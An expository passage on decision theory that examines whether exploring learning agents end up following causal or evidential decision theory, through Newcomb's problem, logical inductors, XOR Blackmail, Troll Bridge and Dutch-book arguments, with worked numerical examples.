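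Softmax learners that start with no preference between the options also tend to end up two-boxing. As long as the chance of one-boxing has never exceeded 50%, the box is full in at most about half of the one-boxing rounds, so one-boxing averages no more than about 5. Two-boxing pays 5 when the box is empty and 15 when it is full, so the learner shifts further towards two-boxing unless luck in the first few rounds favours one-boxing.

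The cycle also survives exploration at a constant rate, if that rate isn't too high. Suppose a random device chooses in 10% of rounds and picks each option equally often, so that *e* stays at 5%. The two pooled averages are equal when the learner favours two-boxing in about 6.3% of rounds. If it favours two-boxing more often, the average for two-boxing falls below the average for one-boxing, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. It one-boxes in 89% of rounds overall and earns about 9.47 per round, compared with 5.25 if it always favoured two-boxing. When exploration takes up more than about 29% of rounds, the learner's actions are too weakly correlated with the option it favoured to sustain the cycle, and it ends up two-boxing wherever it starts. With Newcomb's usual sums, exploration would have to take up about 97% of rounds to have this effect.

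A learner that satisfies P2 doesn't cycle. It settles on two-boxing wherever it starts, because its exploration rounds always favour two-boxing. So if two learners have the same exploration schedule, one can earn almost 10 and the other almost 5, depending on whether they count deliberate rounds.

The cycling learner one-boxes as an evidential agent would, but saying that it follows EDT would be misleading. An agent that knew it nearly always one-boxed would expect 15 from taking both boxes in the next round. The learner's average for two-boxing stays near 10 because it mixes two quite different payoffs, and the learner one-boxes because each attempt to adopt two-boxing lowers that average.

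### Logical inductors

A better-informed learner would notice that the payoffs depend on what it is about to do. Agents based on logical induction can notice this.

*Logical induction* is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including statements about what a program will output. A *logical inductor* runs a market in which trading programs bet on these statements, and it uses the prices as its probabilities. It sets the prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. As a result, its probabilities come to fit every pattern that an efficient program could exploit, including patterns in its own behaviour.

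Researchers in agent foundations have used logical inductors to build versions of both decision theories. The evidential version, *LIEDT*, takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. The causal version, *LICDT*, conditions instead on exploring and taking the action, so it satisfies P2 by design. Its designers meant this to remove the kind of correlation that makes evidential agents one-box.

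Both agents explore without a physical random device. Each explores whenever a certain sentence is true, roughly the claim that the inductor gives that same sentence a probability below ε. If the probability were well above ε, the sentence would always be false, and a trader could profit by betting against it. If it were well below ε, the sentence would always be true, and a trader could profit by betting on it. So the probability stays close to ε, and the sentence is true in about that fraction of cases. No efficient predictor can do much better than assign the sentence probability ε each time. When exploring, each agent takes the action it least expected to take while exploring, so it keeps trying every action.

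Now let a LIEDT agent face a long sequence of Newcomb problems, using an inductor that has run for longer each time. The predictor uses the same inductor, so she can predict the agent only as well as it can predict itself. Let *p* be the inductor's probability that the agent will one-box in the current problem. She fills the closed box with probability *p*, which makes the box worth $1,000,000 × *p* on average. The proof that the agent comes to two-box has three steps:

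1. The inductor has access to *p*, since *p* is one of its own probabilities. Its estimate of what the closed box is worth therefore approaches $1,000,000 × *p*.
2. Exploration keeps the probability of each action above a fixed minimum, so conditioning on an action can enlarge the inductor's errors only by a limited factor. If the minimum is 5%, for instance, the factor is at most 20. As the errors shrink to zero, so do the errors in the conditional expectations.
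3. The conditional expectations therefore approach $1,000,000 × *p* for one box and $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 for both. Once each is within $500 of its limit, two-boxing has the higher expectation in every deliberate round.

After that, the agent one-boxes only when it explores, and *p* falls to match.

LIEDT does not satisfy P2, because it conditions only on the action and not on having explored. It avoids the cycle in the previous example because it doesn't average payoffs from different phases. It knows *p* for the current problem, and *p* screens off the action from the contents of the box. This is the same reasoning as in the theorem about agents that know their own policies, except that here the agent learns its policy over time.

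The proof depends on the predictor's limits. If she always knows what the agent will do, even when it explores, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. LIEDT and LICDT then both one-box. A predictor with much more computing time than the agent could predict exploration by working out whether the exploration sentence is true.

LIEDT and LICDT usually agree. If LIEDT nearly always takes one action, it takes the others only when exploring, so it values them exactly as LICDT does. The two agents can value the favoured action differently only if its payoff in exploration rounds differs from its payoff in other rounds.

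For example, suppose option A pays 10 when the agent chooses it deliberately and 0 when the agent explores it, while option B always pays 5. LICDT values A at 0 and takes B. If LIEDT mostly takes B, it also takes A only when exploring, so it stays with B. But if it mostly takes A and explores in 10% of rounds, its expectation for A is about 9.5, so it has reason to continue. P5 fails here because the effect of A depends on how the agent came to take it.

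Suppose instead that payoffs do not depend on whether the agent was exploring and that they vary continuously with its action probabilities. If either agent settles on a policy, that policy must then be a best response to the payoffs it produces, apart from exploration. The two agents may still settle on different policies of this kind, or never settle. One conjecture is that both can reach the same set of policies if payoffs depend only on the action and the inductor's probabilities for it.

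### Repeating an action or repeating a policy

An agent that lacks such self-knowledge may repeat what has worked before. According to Oesterheld's note on the law of effect, this leads to EDT. A few weeks later, Oesterheld examined what happens when the agent also randomizes, in *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem* (2018).

Randomization makes the law of effect ambiguous. Suppose an agent sets its chance of one-boxing at 80%, randomly draws two-boxing, and gets a high payoff. It could respond by two-boxing more often or by keeping the 80% setting. Two-boxing pays more within any one setting, but settings with a higher chance of one-boxing pay more overall, as in the 2,000-round example. There is a good case for comparing settings, because the agent chooses the setting and the random draw then determines the action. But this takes much more experience, since the agent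 has to try each setting many times to learn its average payoff.

*Policy-gradient* methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms that Bell and colleagues leave to later work, adjust the policy directly, but a simple method of this kind still moves steadily towards two-boxing. After each round, it changes the probability of the action it has just taken by an amount that depends on the reward. On average, these changes follow the slope that the payoff would have if each action's value stayed fixed as the policy changed. If *p* is the chance of one-boxing, then one-boxing is worth 10*p* and two-boxing is worth 10*p* + 5, so that slope is 10*p* − (10*p* + 5) = −5 and the method lowers *p*. But the policy earns 5 + 5*p* on average, so the true slope is +5, and each step towards two-boxing lowers the average payoff.

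### Experiments

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an early experiment with standard learners. In the imagined scenario, two underwater robots are at an oil field with two leaks. Each robot can repair a leak or leave it, and the robots can't communicate. Each robot's payoffs are all losses, and they depend on what the other robot does.

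| | The other repairs | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Do not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Not repairing saves a robot 1,000 whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Newcomb version of the experiment, the other party's action matches the robot's with a fixed probability. Meyer and colleagues often call this number the chance that the other party cooperates, but their formulas for expected utility treat it as the chance of a match. With *m* for that chance, the expected utilities are

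Repair: −2,000 × *m* − 4,000 × (1 − *m*)

Do not repair: −3,000 × *m* − 1,000 × (1 − *m*).

Repairing is the better option when *m* is above 0.75.

Meyer and colleagues tested two epsilon-greedy learners that explored 10% of the time. One kept a plain average of each action's payoffs. The other used SARSA, a common learning rule, and moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Each learner played 10,000 rounds, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. Both learned not to repair when *m* was near zero and to repair when *m* was high. When *m* was about 0.75, the SARSA learner chose roughly at random. The learner with plain averages stayed closer to the expected-utility solution throughout, plausibly because the SARSA learner never stops reacting to its latest payoffs, so small differences get lost in the noise.

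Meyer and colleagues also tried the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, in which the other robot's chance of repairing was fixed regardless of what the learner did. Learners that received only their own payoffs learned not to repair, while those that received the sum of both robots' payoffs learned to repair.

These results fit the evidential formula, but they don't test the argument from exploration. In the Newcomb version, the match applied to whatever the learner did, including the actions its random device picked. P3 therefore failed, and the learners could discover the correlation from exploration rounds alone. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and that ordinary reinforcement learning models can represent these versions. Meyer and colleagues did not test a predictor who could see the learner's policy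 but not its random bits.

In a recent experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the predictor reads the agent's policy. The agent follows *infra-Bayesianism*, an approach in which an agent can consider a set of possible worlds without giving each a probability, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff. They varied the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100% and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, which was to one-box whenever the accuracy was above 55%.

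With prizes of 1 and 10 and a predictor that is 90% accurate, always one-boxing earns 9 on average. If a value-based learner converged to a fixed policy, it would two-box and earn 2 on average.

But the agent did not learn to one-box. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they say it has nothing to learn in this setting. It tested a list of candidate policies in its model of the problem and chose the best. Its caution about worst cases made no difference, because it knew the problem exactly, so the worst case was the same as the ordinary expected payoff. Any agent that knew the same facts and compared whole policies would have one-boxed. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and its variant, where the agent has to randomize.

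A learning agent could get the same benefit by learning to predict its payoff from its policy. Bell and colleagues mention recent work on such methods, which would in principle avoid the problems their own learners have, but they say it is unclear how practical the methods are.

### When an overseer gives the reward

All of these learners receive their actual winnings as reward. Often a person or another system assigns the reward instead, and must estimate how well the agent did. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer and shows that this estimate can introduce its own decision theory.

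He assumes that the overseer scores each action by the utility she expects from it. She may use the conditional expectation E[U | a] or the causal expectation E[U | do(a)], and the agent may use either kind of expectation to maximise its score. Which decision theory the agent's behaviour follows depends on what the overseer observes.

If she sees the winnings, she learns nothing more from the action about how much utility the agent achieved. Both of her formulas then give the same score, which depends only on the outcome. The agent's own decision theory therefore determines its choice, since an evidential agent maximises E[U | a] and a causal agent maximises E[U | do(a)].

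If the overseer sees only the agent's action, the score she gives it depends on her decision theory. The action causes the score and has no other connection with it, so an evidential agent and a causal agent expect the same score from each action. For example, the predictor might foresee the agent's action with 90% accuracy, while a causal overseer thinks the closed box had an even chance of being full.

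| What the overseer does | Score for one box | Score for both boxes | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the action and uses E[U given a] | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| Sees only the action and uses E[U given do(a)] | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |

Under the causal overseer, an exploring agent would learn to two-box. One-boxing would win more money in its exploration rounds, but the agent cannot see its winnings. It would receive a score of $501,000 per round while winning $101,000 on average.

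After the agent has one-boxed, a causal overseer agrees with an evidential overseer that the agent has probably won the million, and that $900,000 is the best estimate of its winnings. If she reports that figure, she trains the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to two-box, she has to give scores that differ from her own estimates.

An overseer who sees both the action and part of the outcome falls between these cases. Oesterheld advises designers in that situation to make sure that she and the agent follow the same decision theory. If the designers want her theory to determine what the agent does, she must score each action before she learns anything about its results. The scores will then be less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly.

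## Two cases where random trials mislead: XOR Blackmail and Troll Bridge

P4 and P5 are easy to satisfy in Newcomb's problem because the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, and most predictors treat a random choice like a deliberate one. Two other thought experiments each violate one of these premises. In XOR Blackmail, the agent's random bits help determine what it observes, which P4 rules out. In Troll Bridge, an action has a different effect when the agent takes it at random, which P5 rules out.

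### A letter demanding money

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an early version of XOR Blackmail called Evidential Blackmail. An artificial agent that trades shares has heard a rumour of a scandal at a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance that the scandal is real, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty finds out whether it is real. She can also predict the agent perfectly from its source code. She sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The letter explains this rule but doesn't say which of the two is true. The "one or the other but not both" condition is called *exclusive or*, or XOR, which gave the later version by Yudkowsky and Soares its name.

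An evidential agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. A causal agent reasons that the scandal has either happened or not, and that paying cannot change this. If *r* is its probability of a scandal after reading the letter, it expects to lose $150 million × *r* by refusing and $100 million more by paying, so it refuses.

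Evidential agents end up poorer in XOR Blackmail, whereas in Newcomb's problem they end up richer. When there is no scandal, the researcher writes to an agent that always pays, so that agent loses about $100.2 million on average. An agent that always refuses loses $0.6 million on average, although scandals are equally common for both.

Causal agents do pay some blackmailers. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher plants a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays her $100 million. She does this only when she is quite sure that the agent will pay. A causal agent pays because paying stops the virus, although an agent known to refuse would never have faced the demand. Random trials would also favor paying, since it prevents the loss. They can make paying look effective in XOR Blackmail too, even though it prevents nothing there.

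### Ten thousand rounds

Suppose an agent faces such a blackmailer over many rounds. A disaster strikes in 1% of rounds and costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer asks for $1,000. In each round, a random device determines whether the agent will pay if a letter comes, with a 10% chance that it will. The blackmailer can foresee the device's output. On average, 10,000 rounds go as follows.

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
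|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Disasters | 10 | 90 |
| Letters received | 990 | 90 |
| Disasters in rounds with a letter | 0 | 90 |
| Average loss in rounds with a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss in all rounds | $10,990 | $10,000 |

The disaster rate is 1% whether the agent would pay or refuse. But in the 1,080 rounds with a letter, every agent that refused suffered a disaster and no agent that paid did. An agent that learns only from those rounds concludes that paying saves it $999,000. The evidence against this is in the 8,920 rounds without a letter. In 10 of them, a disaster struck an agent that would have paid, and in the other 8,910, an agent that would have refused came to no harm.

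The letter works like the bell that rang when two coins matched. The disaster and the random bits are independent, but the letter depends on both.

As worded, P3 fails too, because it covers the prediction and the blackmailer foresees the bits. But the proof uses P3 only to establish that the bits are independent of whatever affects the payoff. Here that is just the disaster, and the bits are independent of it. The proof breaks down in step 2, which uses P4 to replace P(o | z, b), the probability of the observation given the state and the random bits, with P(o | z). When a disaster has struck, the probability of a letter does depend on the bits, since it is 0 if the device picked paying and 1 if it picked refusing. Step 2 therefore gives a 90/1,080, or 8.3%, chance of a disaster after a letter for both outputs, while Bayes' rule gives 0% for paying and 100% for refusing.

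Knowing its own policy doesn't help the agent. An agent that knows it pays 10% of the time puts the chance of a disaster at 8.3% when the letter arrives, but that chance still falls to 0% if it supposes that it pays. The policy screens off the action from whatever shaped the policy, but it can't remove the connection that the letter creates between paying and the disaster, because the blackmailer based the letter on the action itself. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer cases like this to the smoking case as a test of EDT because neither ratification nor the tickle defence helps the evidential agent.

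### A causal design that pays

Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, proved that LICDT, the logical-inductor agent meant to be causal, also pays. In his version, the agent can do no better than assign the disaster a 1% chance, the blackmailer asks for half of what the disaster would cost, and the agent knows it has received the letter.

When the agent receives a letter and explores, there is a disaster if it refuses to pay and none if it pays. A logical inductor learns to predict this accurately, so LICDT's estimates favour paying, and it pays when it isn't exploring. The evidential version, LIEDT, also pays. Both agents therefore disagree with CDT as philosophers usually understand it. In effect, they obey the law of logical causality, treating the disaster as something their payment prevents.

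Demski adds, without giving a proof, that both agents refuse if the blackmailer is fallible. How fallible she has to be depends on how much she demands relative to the cost of the disaster. Suppose she foresees the agent's action with probability *s* and otherwise guesses at random, predicting payment 10% of the time to match the agent's policy. If she demands half the cost of the disaster, paying looks better in the trials only when *s* is above about 90%. If she demands a thousandth of the cost, as in the table, *s* needs to be only about 0.12%, so even a very poor predictor can mislead the agent.

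Demski later noticed that these agents can also refuse for a bad reason. Suppose the agent explores by taking any action it considers less than 5% likely, and disasters strike in 0.1% of rounds. If it would pay in 5% of all rounds, nearly all its letters would arrive in rounds when it was going to pay, so on receiving one it would be about 98% sure of paying. Refusing would then be less than 5% likely, so the exploration rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and writes only if a disaster has struck. The agent therefore refuses nearly always, which is the right policy, but it does so because it keeps expecting to pay.

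XOR Blackmail also changed Demski's view of his theorem about agents that know their own policies. The theorem is still valid, because its framework cannot represent the problem, but he added a note calling the case a "counterexample-in-spirit". He had expected to say that nobody has a good account of what causes what when agents can't learn about causes by experimenting. XOR Blackmail seemed different to him, because the intuition that paying has no effect on the disaster might rest on more than wishful thinking. He did not know where the notion of causation behind that intuition comes from, or whether to trust it.

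One possible source is the rounds without a letter. In the last row of the table, the agent loses $990 more per round when the device picks paying, because it pays $1,000 in the 99% of rounds with no disaster. Similarly, a medical researcher may count every patient she assigned to a treatment, including those who never came back. An agent could learn to refuse in this way if it chose its response before any letter came and then found out in every round whether a disaster had struck. But it would then be assigning values to responses to a possible letter, whereas in the argument from exploration the agent assigns values to actions, given what it has already observed.

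### A bridge that blows up

Troll Bridge comes from work by the researcher Sam Eisenstat. *Musings on Exploration* gives a version for agents that explore. An agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing a bridge safely. If the agent crosses as an exploration, and only then, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the agent explores in 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, crossing in half of them and staying in the other half. The bridge blows up in all 500 exploratory crossings, so the agent's exploration-only estimate for crossing is 0. Its estimate for staying is 0.5. An agent that satisfies P2 therefore stays in all 9,000 deliberate rounds, although it could have crossed safely in every one. It earns an average of 0.475 per round, compared with 0.925 if it had crossed in those 9,000 rounds.

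P1 to P4 all hold. Every action gets tried, the device's output is independent of anything already settled, and the agent observes nothing beforehand. The proof fails at step 4, which assumes that an action's average payoff when explored is its payoff in general. *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen*, an introductory essay on causal models, describes a similar problem in a drug trial. A noise generator assigns patients to drug A at random, but someone else uses the same output to give those patients drug B, so the trial can't show the effect of drug A alone. The troll's explosives are like drug B, because only agents that cross the bridge as a result of exploration encounter them.

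Ordinary learners, which average over all their rounds, may do better, depending on how they start. If such a learner starts by staying, it crosses only when exploring, gets 0 each time, and never switches. If it starts by crossing, 90 of every 95 crossings are deliberate and earn 1. Its average for crossing drops below 0.5 only if explosions ever outnumber safe crossings. If it crosses when its averages tie, there is a 1 in 18 chance that this ever happens and a 17 in 18 chance that it keeps crossing indefinitely.

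### Agents that reason about the troll

More reflective agents can fail even with a good record. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version of Troll Bridge without a bridge. The agent chooses between a safe option that always yields 5 and a risky option that yields 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not. It takes the risky option only if it can prove from those axioms that the option yields 10.

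Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* extends the problem to agents that explore. Crossing pays 10, staying pays 0, and an explosion costs 10. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if its axioms are inconsistent. The agent respects any proof it finds, and it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing costs 10 in this round.
2. The agent, knowing this proof, would not cross by choice, since staying costs nothing. If it does cross, it must be exploring, or its axioms must be inconsistent.
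3. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing does cost 10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing costs 10, then crossing costs 10.

By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system of axioms that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can therefore prove that crossing loses 10, so it doesn't cross. Since it now crosses only when exploring, each crossing does lose 10.

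A logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time it deliberately crosses, before it finds this proof and stops. In a version without random exploration, the agent doesn't cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion, because it is certain that crossing would lead to one.

Demski distinguishes this from a simple learner that only keeps averages. Such a learner will cross if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. If it doesn't cross, he sees nothing wrong with that, since anyone would avoid a fire that had burned them every time they touched it. He takes the point of Troll Bridge to be that logical reasoning makes the agent sure that crossing would be disastrous, whatever it believed at first. But the argument from exploration is about learning from trials, so the simple learner is enough to show that P5 can fail.

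### Whether the troll is fair

*Musings on Exploration* argues that failing Troll Bridge shouldn't count against exploring agents, because random trials are one of the main ways to learn what causes what, and the troll attacks exactly that ability. It shows how to adapt the troll to other solutions to the bandit problem. Some learners give untried actions inflated values, or take neglected actions at a slowly falling rate. A troll that reacts to those mechanisms can keep these learners off the bridge if their initial estimate of crossing is low enough. Other learners add a bonus to each action's expected payoff for what they would learn by taking it, and a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll reacted to the thought of trying something unusual.

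The post suggests one exception, *Thompson sampling*. The learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, so it has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. If the learner gives a 30% chance to the bridge being safe, crossing has an expected payoff of 0.3, below the 0.5 for staying, but the learner still crosses 30% of the time. A commenter objected that this is also randomizing, and the author agreed that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses without rating crossing highest.

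The post criticizes exploration because an agent that keeps exploring in a world with irreversible traps will eventually fall into one, for instance by flying downwards when it is already near the ground. It proposes that agents try an action only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. This rule would not get them across the bridge, since a troll can react to exploration chosen for its information as easily as to exploration decided by a coin toss.

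Demski reaches a similar position from his comparison of LICDT and LIEDT. He expects EDT and CDT to agree under several conditions, one of which is that the environment doesn't behave differently when the agent explores. He calls a problem *fair* if, in the long run, payoffs depend only on which actions the agent takes and how often, and are the same in exploration rounds as in others. He argues that if payoffs could depend on an agent's reasons for acting, then for any decision theory, someone could design a problem that punishes it. He would still like agents to cope with some unfair problems. His agents use self-referential sentences to determine when to explore, in an attempt to hide exploration from anything that might react to it, but he notes that this fails in another variant of Troll Bridge.

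These replies defend the learner well, since it could hardly have done better with its evidence, but they don't defend the claim that exploration turns EDT into CDT. Under either theory, an agent that knew the troll's rule and knew it was not exploring would value crossing at 1, and so would cross. The estimate based only on exploration is 0, which matches neither theory. Calling the problem unfair amounts to saying that the argument holds only in environments that satisfy P5.

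Some ordinary environments fail to meet it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers gambling machines with software that analyses the gambler's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two machines, and that whichever one a gambler is inclined to play pays $10 on average while the other pays $30. In a trial, a random device sends her to her preferred machine half the time, so each machine averages $20 and neither looks better. When she chooses for herself, she averages $10. The paper's remedy is counterfactual randomization, in which the agent records what it was about to do before the device overrides it, and so learns the effect of each action for each inclination. The gambler would learn to always play the machine she is not inclined to play, and would average $30. This would not help on the bridge, because the troll blows it up whenever the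 agent explores, whatever the agent was inclined to do.

XOR Blackmail is harder to dismiss as unfair than Troll Bridge. The blackmailer does not care whether the agent pays by deliberation or at random, and the payoffs after a letter are the same either way, so the problem meets Demski's condition. Excluding environments that react to exploration therefore rules out Troll Bridge but not XOR Blackmail. The argument also needs P4, which requires that nobody who shapes the agent's observations can foresee its random bits.

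An agent can sometimes arrange this itself. Suppose it reads the letter first and only then consults a physical source of randomness, so the blackmailer can base her prediction only on the agent's 10% chance of paying. The chance of a disaster after a letter is then 8.3% whichever response the device picks. In the exploration rounds, the agent loses $83,333 on average by refusing and $84,333 by paying, so it learns to refuse. The troll, however, acts after the agent has started across the bridge, so the agent would have to prevent it from ever finding out that the device made the choice.

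## Actions that are almost never taken, and the claim that the causal agent should change

P1 requires the agent to keep exploring every action, whatever it has observed. In practice, designers often reduce exploration over time because it lowers the agent's reward. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that agents would remove the exploration step from their own code as they matured.

### Rare actions

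E[U | a] is still defined when the agent rarely takes *a*, but it is harder to estimate. As in the proof about logical inductors, conditioning on an action can multiply an error by up to 1/P(a). An error of $1 can become $1,000 if P(a) is 0.1%, and $100,000 if it is 0.001%. With Newcomb's usual prizes, an error of $1,000 is enough to hide the advantage of two-boxing. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem in which the same factor limits a broad class of estimators.

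Rare actions can also have unusual causes. The researcher Alex Appel gives an example in the discussion of Demski's essay *Dutch-Booking CDT*. An agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10, so it goes left. Occasionally a cosmic ray hits its circuits, which reduces its payoff by 1,000 and makes it go right. Suppose this happens once in a million rounds.

| Chance of exploring the right path | Share of right-path trips due to cosmic rays | E[U given right path] |
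|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | −11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | −510 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% | −1,009 |

The causal expectation is about −10 in every row, and so is the exploration-only estimate, because the random device does not attract cosmic rays. But in the last row the agent gets a new data point for that estimate only about once every billion rounds. P2 keeps the estimate causal, but P1 nearly fails, so the agent has almost no data to base the estimate on.

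### Probability zero

If an agent is certain not to take an action, the expectation conditional on that action is undefined. *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, counts this among the important arguments for CDT. He had left it out of his earlier case for EDT.

The standard illustration is the "5 and 10" problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain it will take the $5, its expected value conditional on taking the $10 is undefined. If its software fills in a low number, it takes the $5, as it was certain it would. Jessica Taylor, who works on agent foundations, noticed that this trap is very unstable, because if the agent gives taking the $10 any positive probability, its expected value conditional on that action is exactly $10.

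In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor admits only beliefs that are limits of beliefs under which every action has positive probability. She proves that an evidential agent with such beliefs always takes the $10. Game theorists use a similar idea, trembling-hand equilibrium, in which a strategy must still make sense when players make tiny mistakes. Taylor also points out that although CDT always gives an answer, a causal agent in a deterministic world must imagine a broken physical law to consider an action it doesn't take, and that broken law might have further consequences.

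Adding a little noise and then letting it vanish works for the bills because the $10 bill is worth $10 however the agent comes to take it. In other problems, an action's value in the limit depends on the kind of noise. As the right path becomes rare, its value approaches −1,010 if exploration fades while cosmic rays continue, but −10 if cosmic rays fade faster than exploration. The same problem arose with the copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The choice of limit can therefore determine whether EDT's value for an action matches the causal one.

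### Correcting causal expectations by experience

For a time, Demski argued that experience should move the causal agent towards EDT, rather than the evidential agent towards CDT. Demski (2018) proposes in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* that an agent's expectations about its actions should not contain errors it could systematically correct.

In his example, an agent plays a coin-matching game against an opponent who sees the agent's move before replying. A win is worth 1, but the agent never wins. A causal agent treats the opponent's reply as fixed while it chooses. It knows that one of its options would win but not which, so it expects 1/2 from each. If it can also decline to play and receive 1/4, it still plays. Over 1,000 rounds, it expects 500 and gets 0, while declining would have earned it 250. An evidential agent expects 0 from playing, so it declines.

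An exploring agent that obeyed P2 would decline too. The opponent sees the move even when the random device picks it, so P3 fails and the exploration rounds also average 0, which supports the evidential figure.

Demski's major caveat is that his principle doesn't cover actions the agent stops taking, because experience corrects an expectation about an action only if the agent keeps taking it.

### Demski's Dutch book

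A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* constructs one using a version of Death in Damascus in which the traveller can stay or run, and Death always foresees where she will be. A causal agent takes each option half the time and, treating Death's location as fixed, expects to escape half the time. A bookmaker then makes two offers.

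1. As part of the choice itself, the traveller may pay 1 for a bet that pays 3 if she escapes. Its causal expectation is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she buys it.
2. Once she has acted, but before she learns anything new, the bookmaker offers her 0.5 in return for a promise to pay him 3 if she escapes. She is no longer evaluating an intervention, so she uses her ordinary probabilities, which give her no chance of escaping. She accepts.
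3. The two payments of 3 cancel. She has paid 1 and received 0.5, so she loses 0.5 whether she escapes or not.

The traveller may foresee all this and still buy the first bet, because the bookmaker will offer her the second either way. By her causal calculation, buying both bets is worth −0.5 and buying only the second is worth −1.

Demski later replaced this example with a more general argument, which works for any action that has positive probability and whose causal and conditional expectations differ. Suppose an agent favours two-boxing but one-boxes 5% of the time, and a predictor foresees its actions with 99% accuracy. The closed box is full in 5.9% of rounds, so one-boxing has a causal expectation of $59,000, but its conditional expectation is $990,000.

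1. Before the decision, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract for $20,000. If the agent one-boxes, the contract pays its winnings minus $59,000. If it two-boxes, the contract is void. The agent values this at 5% × $931,000 = $46,550 and buys.
2. As part of the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $10,000. The causal agent now values the contract at zero whichever option it considers. If it one-boxes, it expects to win $59,000, and if it two-boxes, the contract is void. So it sells.
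3. The agent no longer has the contract and is $10,000 poorer.

The bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks. His profit is limited by what the agent will pay at the start, which shrinks as the chance of one-boxing falls. The contract is worth $979 to the agent if that chance is 0.1% and $98 if it is 0.01%, and at zero the agent pays nothing. So the argument is weakest where P1 nearly fails, because a causal agent loses almost nothing by being badly wrong about an action it hardly ever takes.

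Suppose the agent one-boxes only when a random device makes it do so, in 5% of rounds, and the device also makes it keep the contract in those rounds. The agent then loses $10,000 per round in the other 95% but gains an average of $911,000 when the device acts, for an overall average gain of $36,050 per round. Demski accepts that such an agent escapes the Dutch book, but objects that CDT still advises selling in every case, and that a theory of rational choice ought to give good advice to agents that explore.

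### Losing money in one decision

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler trap that needs only one choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average by buying, and an evidential agent buys neither.

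A causal agent buys a box. Let *p0*, *p1* and *p2* be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 and box 2, respectively. He then thinks box 1 is full with probability *p0* + *p2* and box 2 with probability *p0* + *p1*. These sum to at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, and he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying it. After buying the box, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

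The seller does not need to be very accurate. If she is right 51% of the time and uses a prize of $2.02, the causal buyer expects to gain a cent but loses about a cent on average.

Exploration can lead a learner into the same trap. Suppose the seller repeats the offer many times and correctly predicts 75% of the buyer's deliberate choices but cannot predict his random device. At least one box contains $3 in every round and the two together cost $2, so at least one box must average a profit of 50 cents or more in the exploration rounds. A buyer who obeys P2 therefore buys a box in every deliberate round and loses an average of 25 cents per round. All five premises hold, and the exploration-only estimates are correct causal expectations. If the seller could also predict the device, both boxes would average a loss of 25 cents in exploration rounds and the buyer would learn to refuse.

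Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes for 20 cents. The causal buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects to lose 25 cents on that purchase, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers.

### Whether the bets are fair

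A defender of CDT can object that the bets change the decision. In Appel's example, a bet that pays well for going right might make going right the best choice. The agent would then do it deliberately, and it would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray. Demski answers that the bookmaker can keep the stakes too small to affect the choice. With cosmic rays hitting once in a million rounds, the bets cost the agent 0.9 millionths of a unit. The argument also assumes that buying a contract does not alter the agent's later behaviour, but ordinary Dutch books make similar assumptions.

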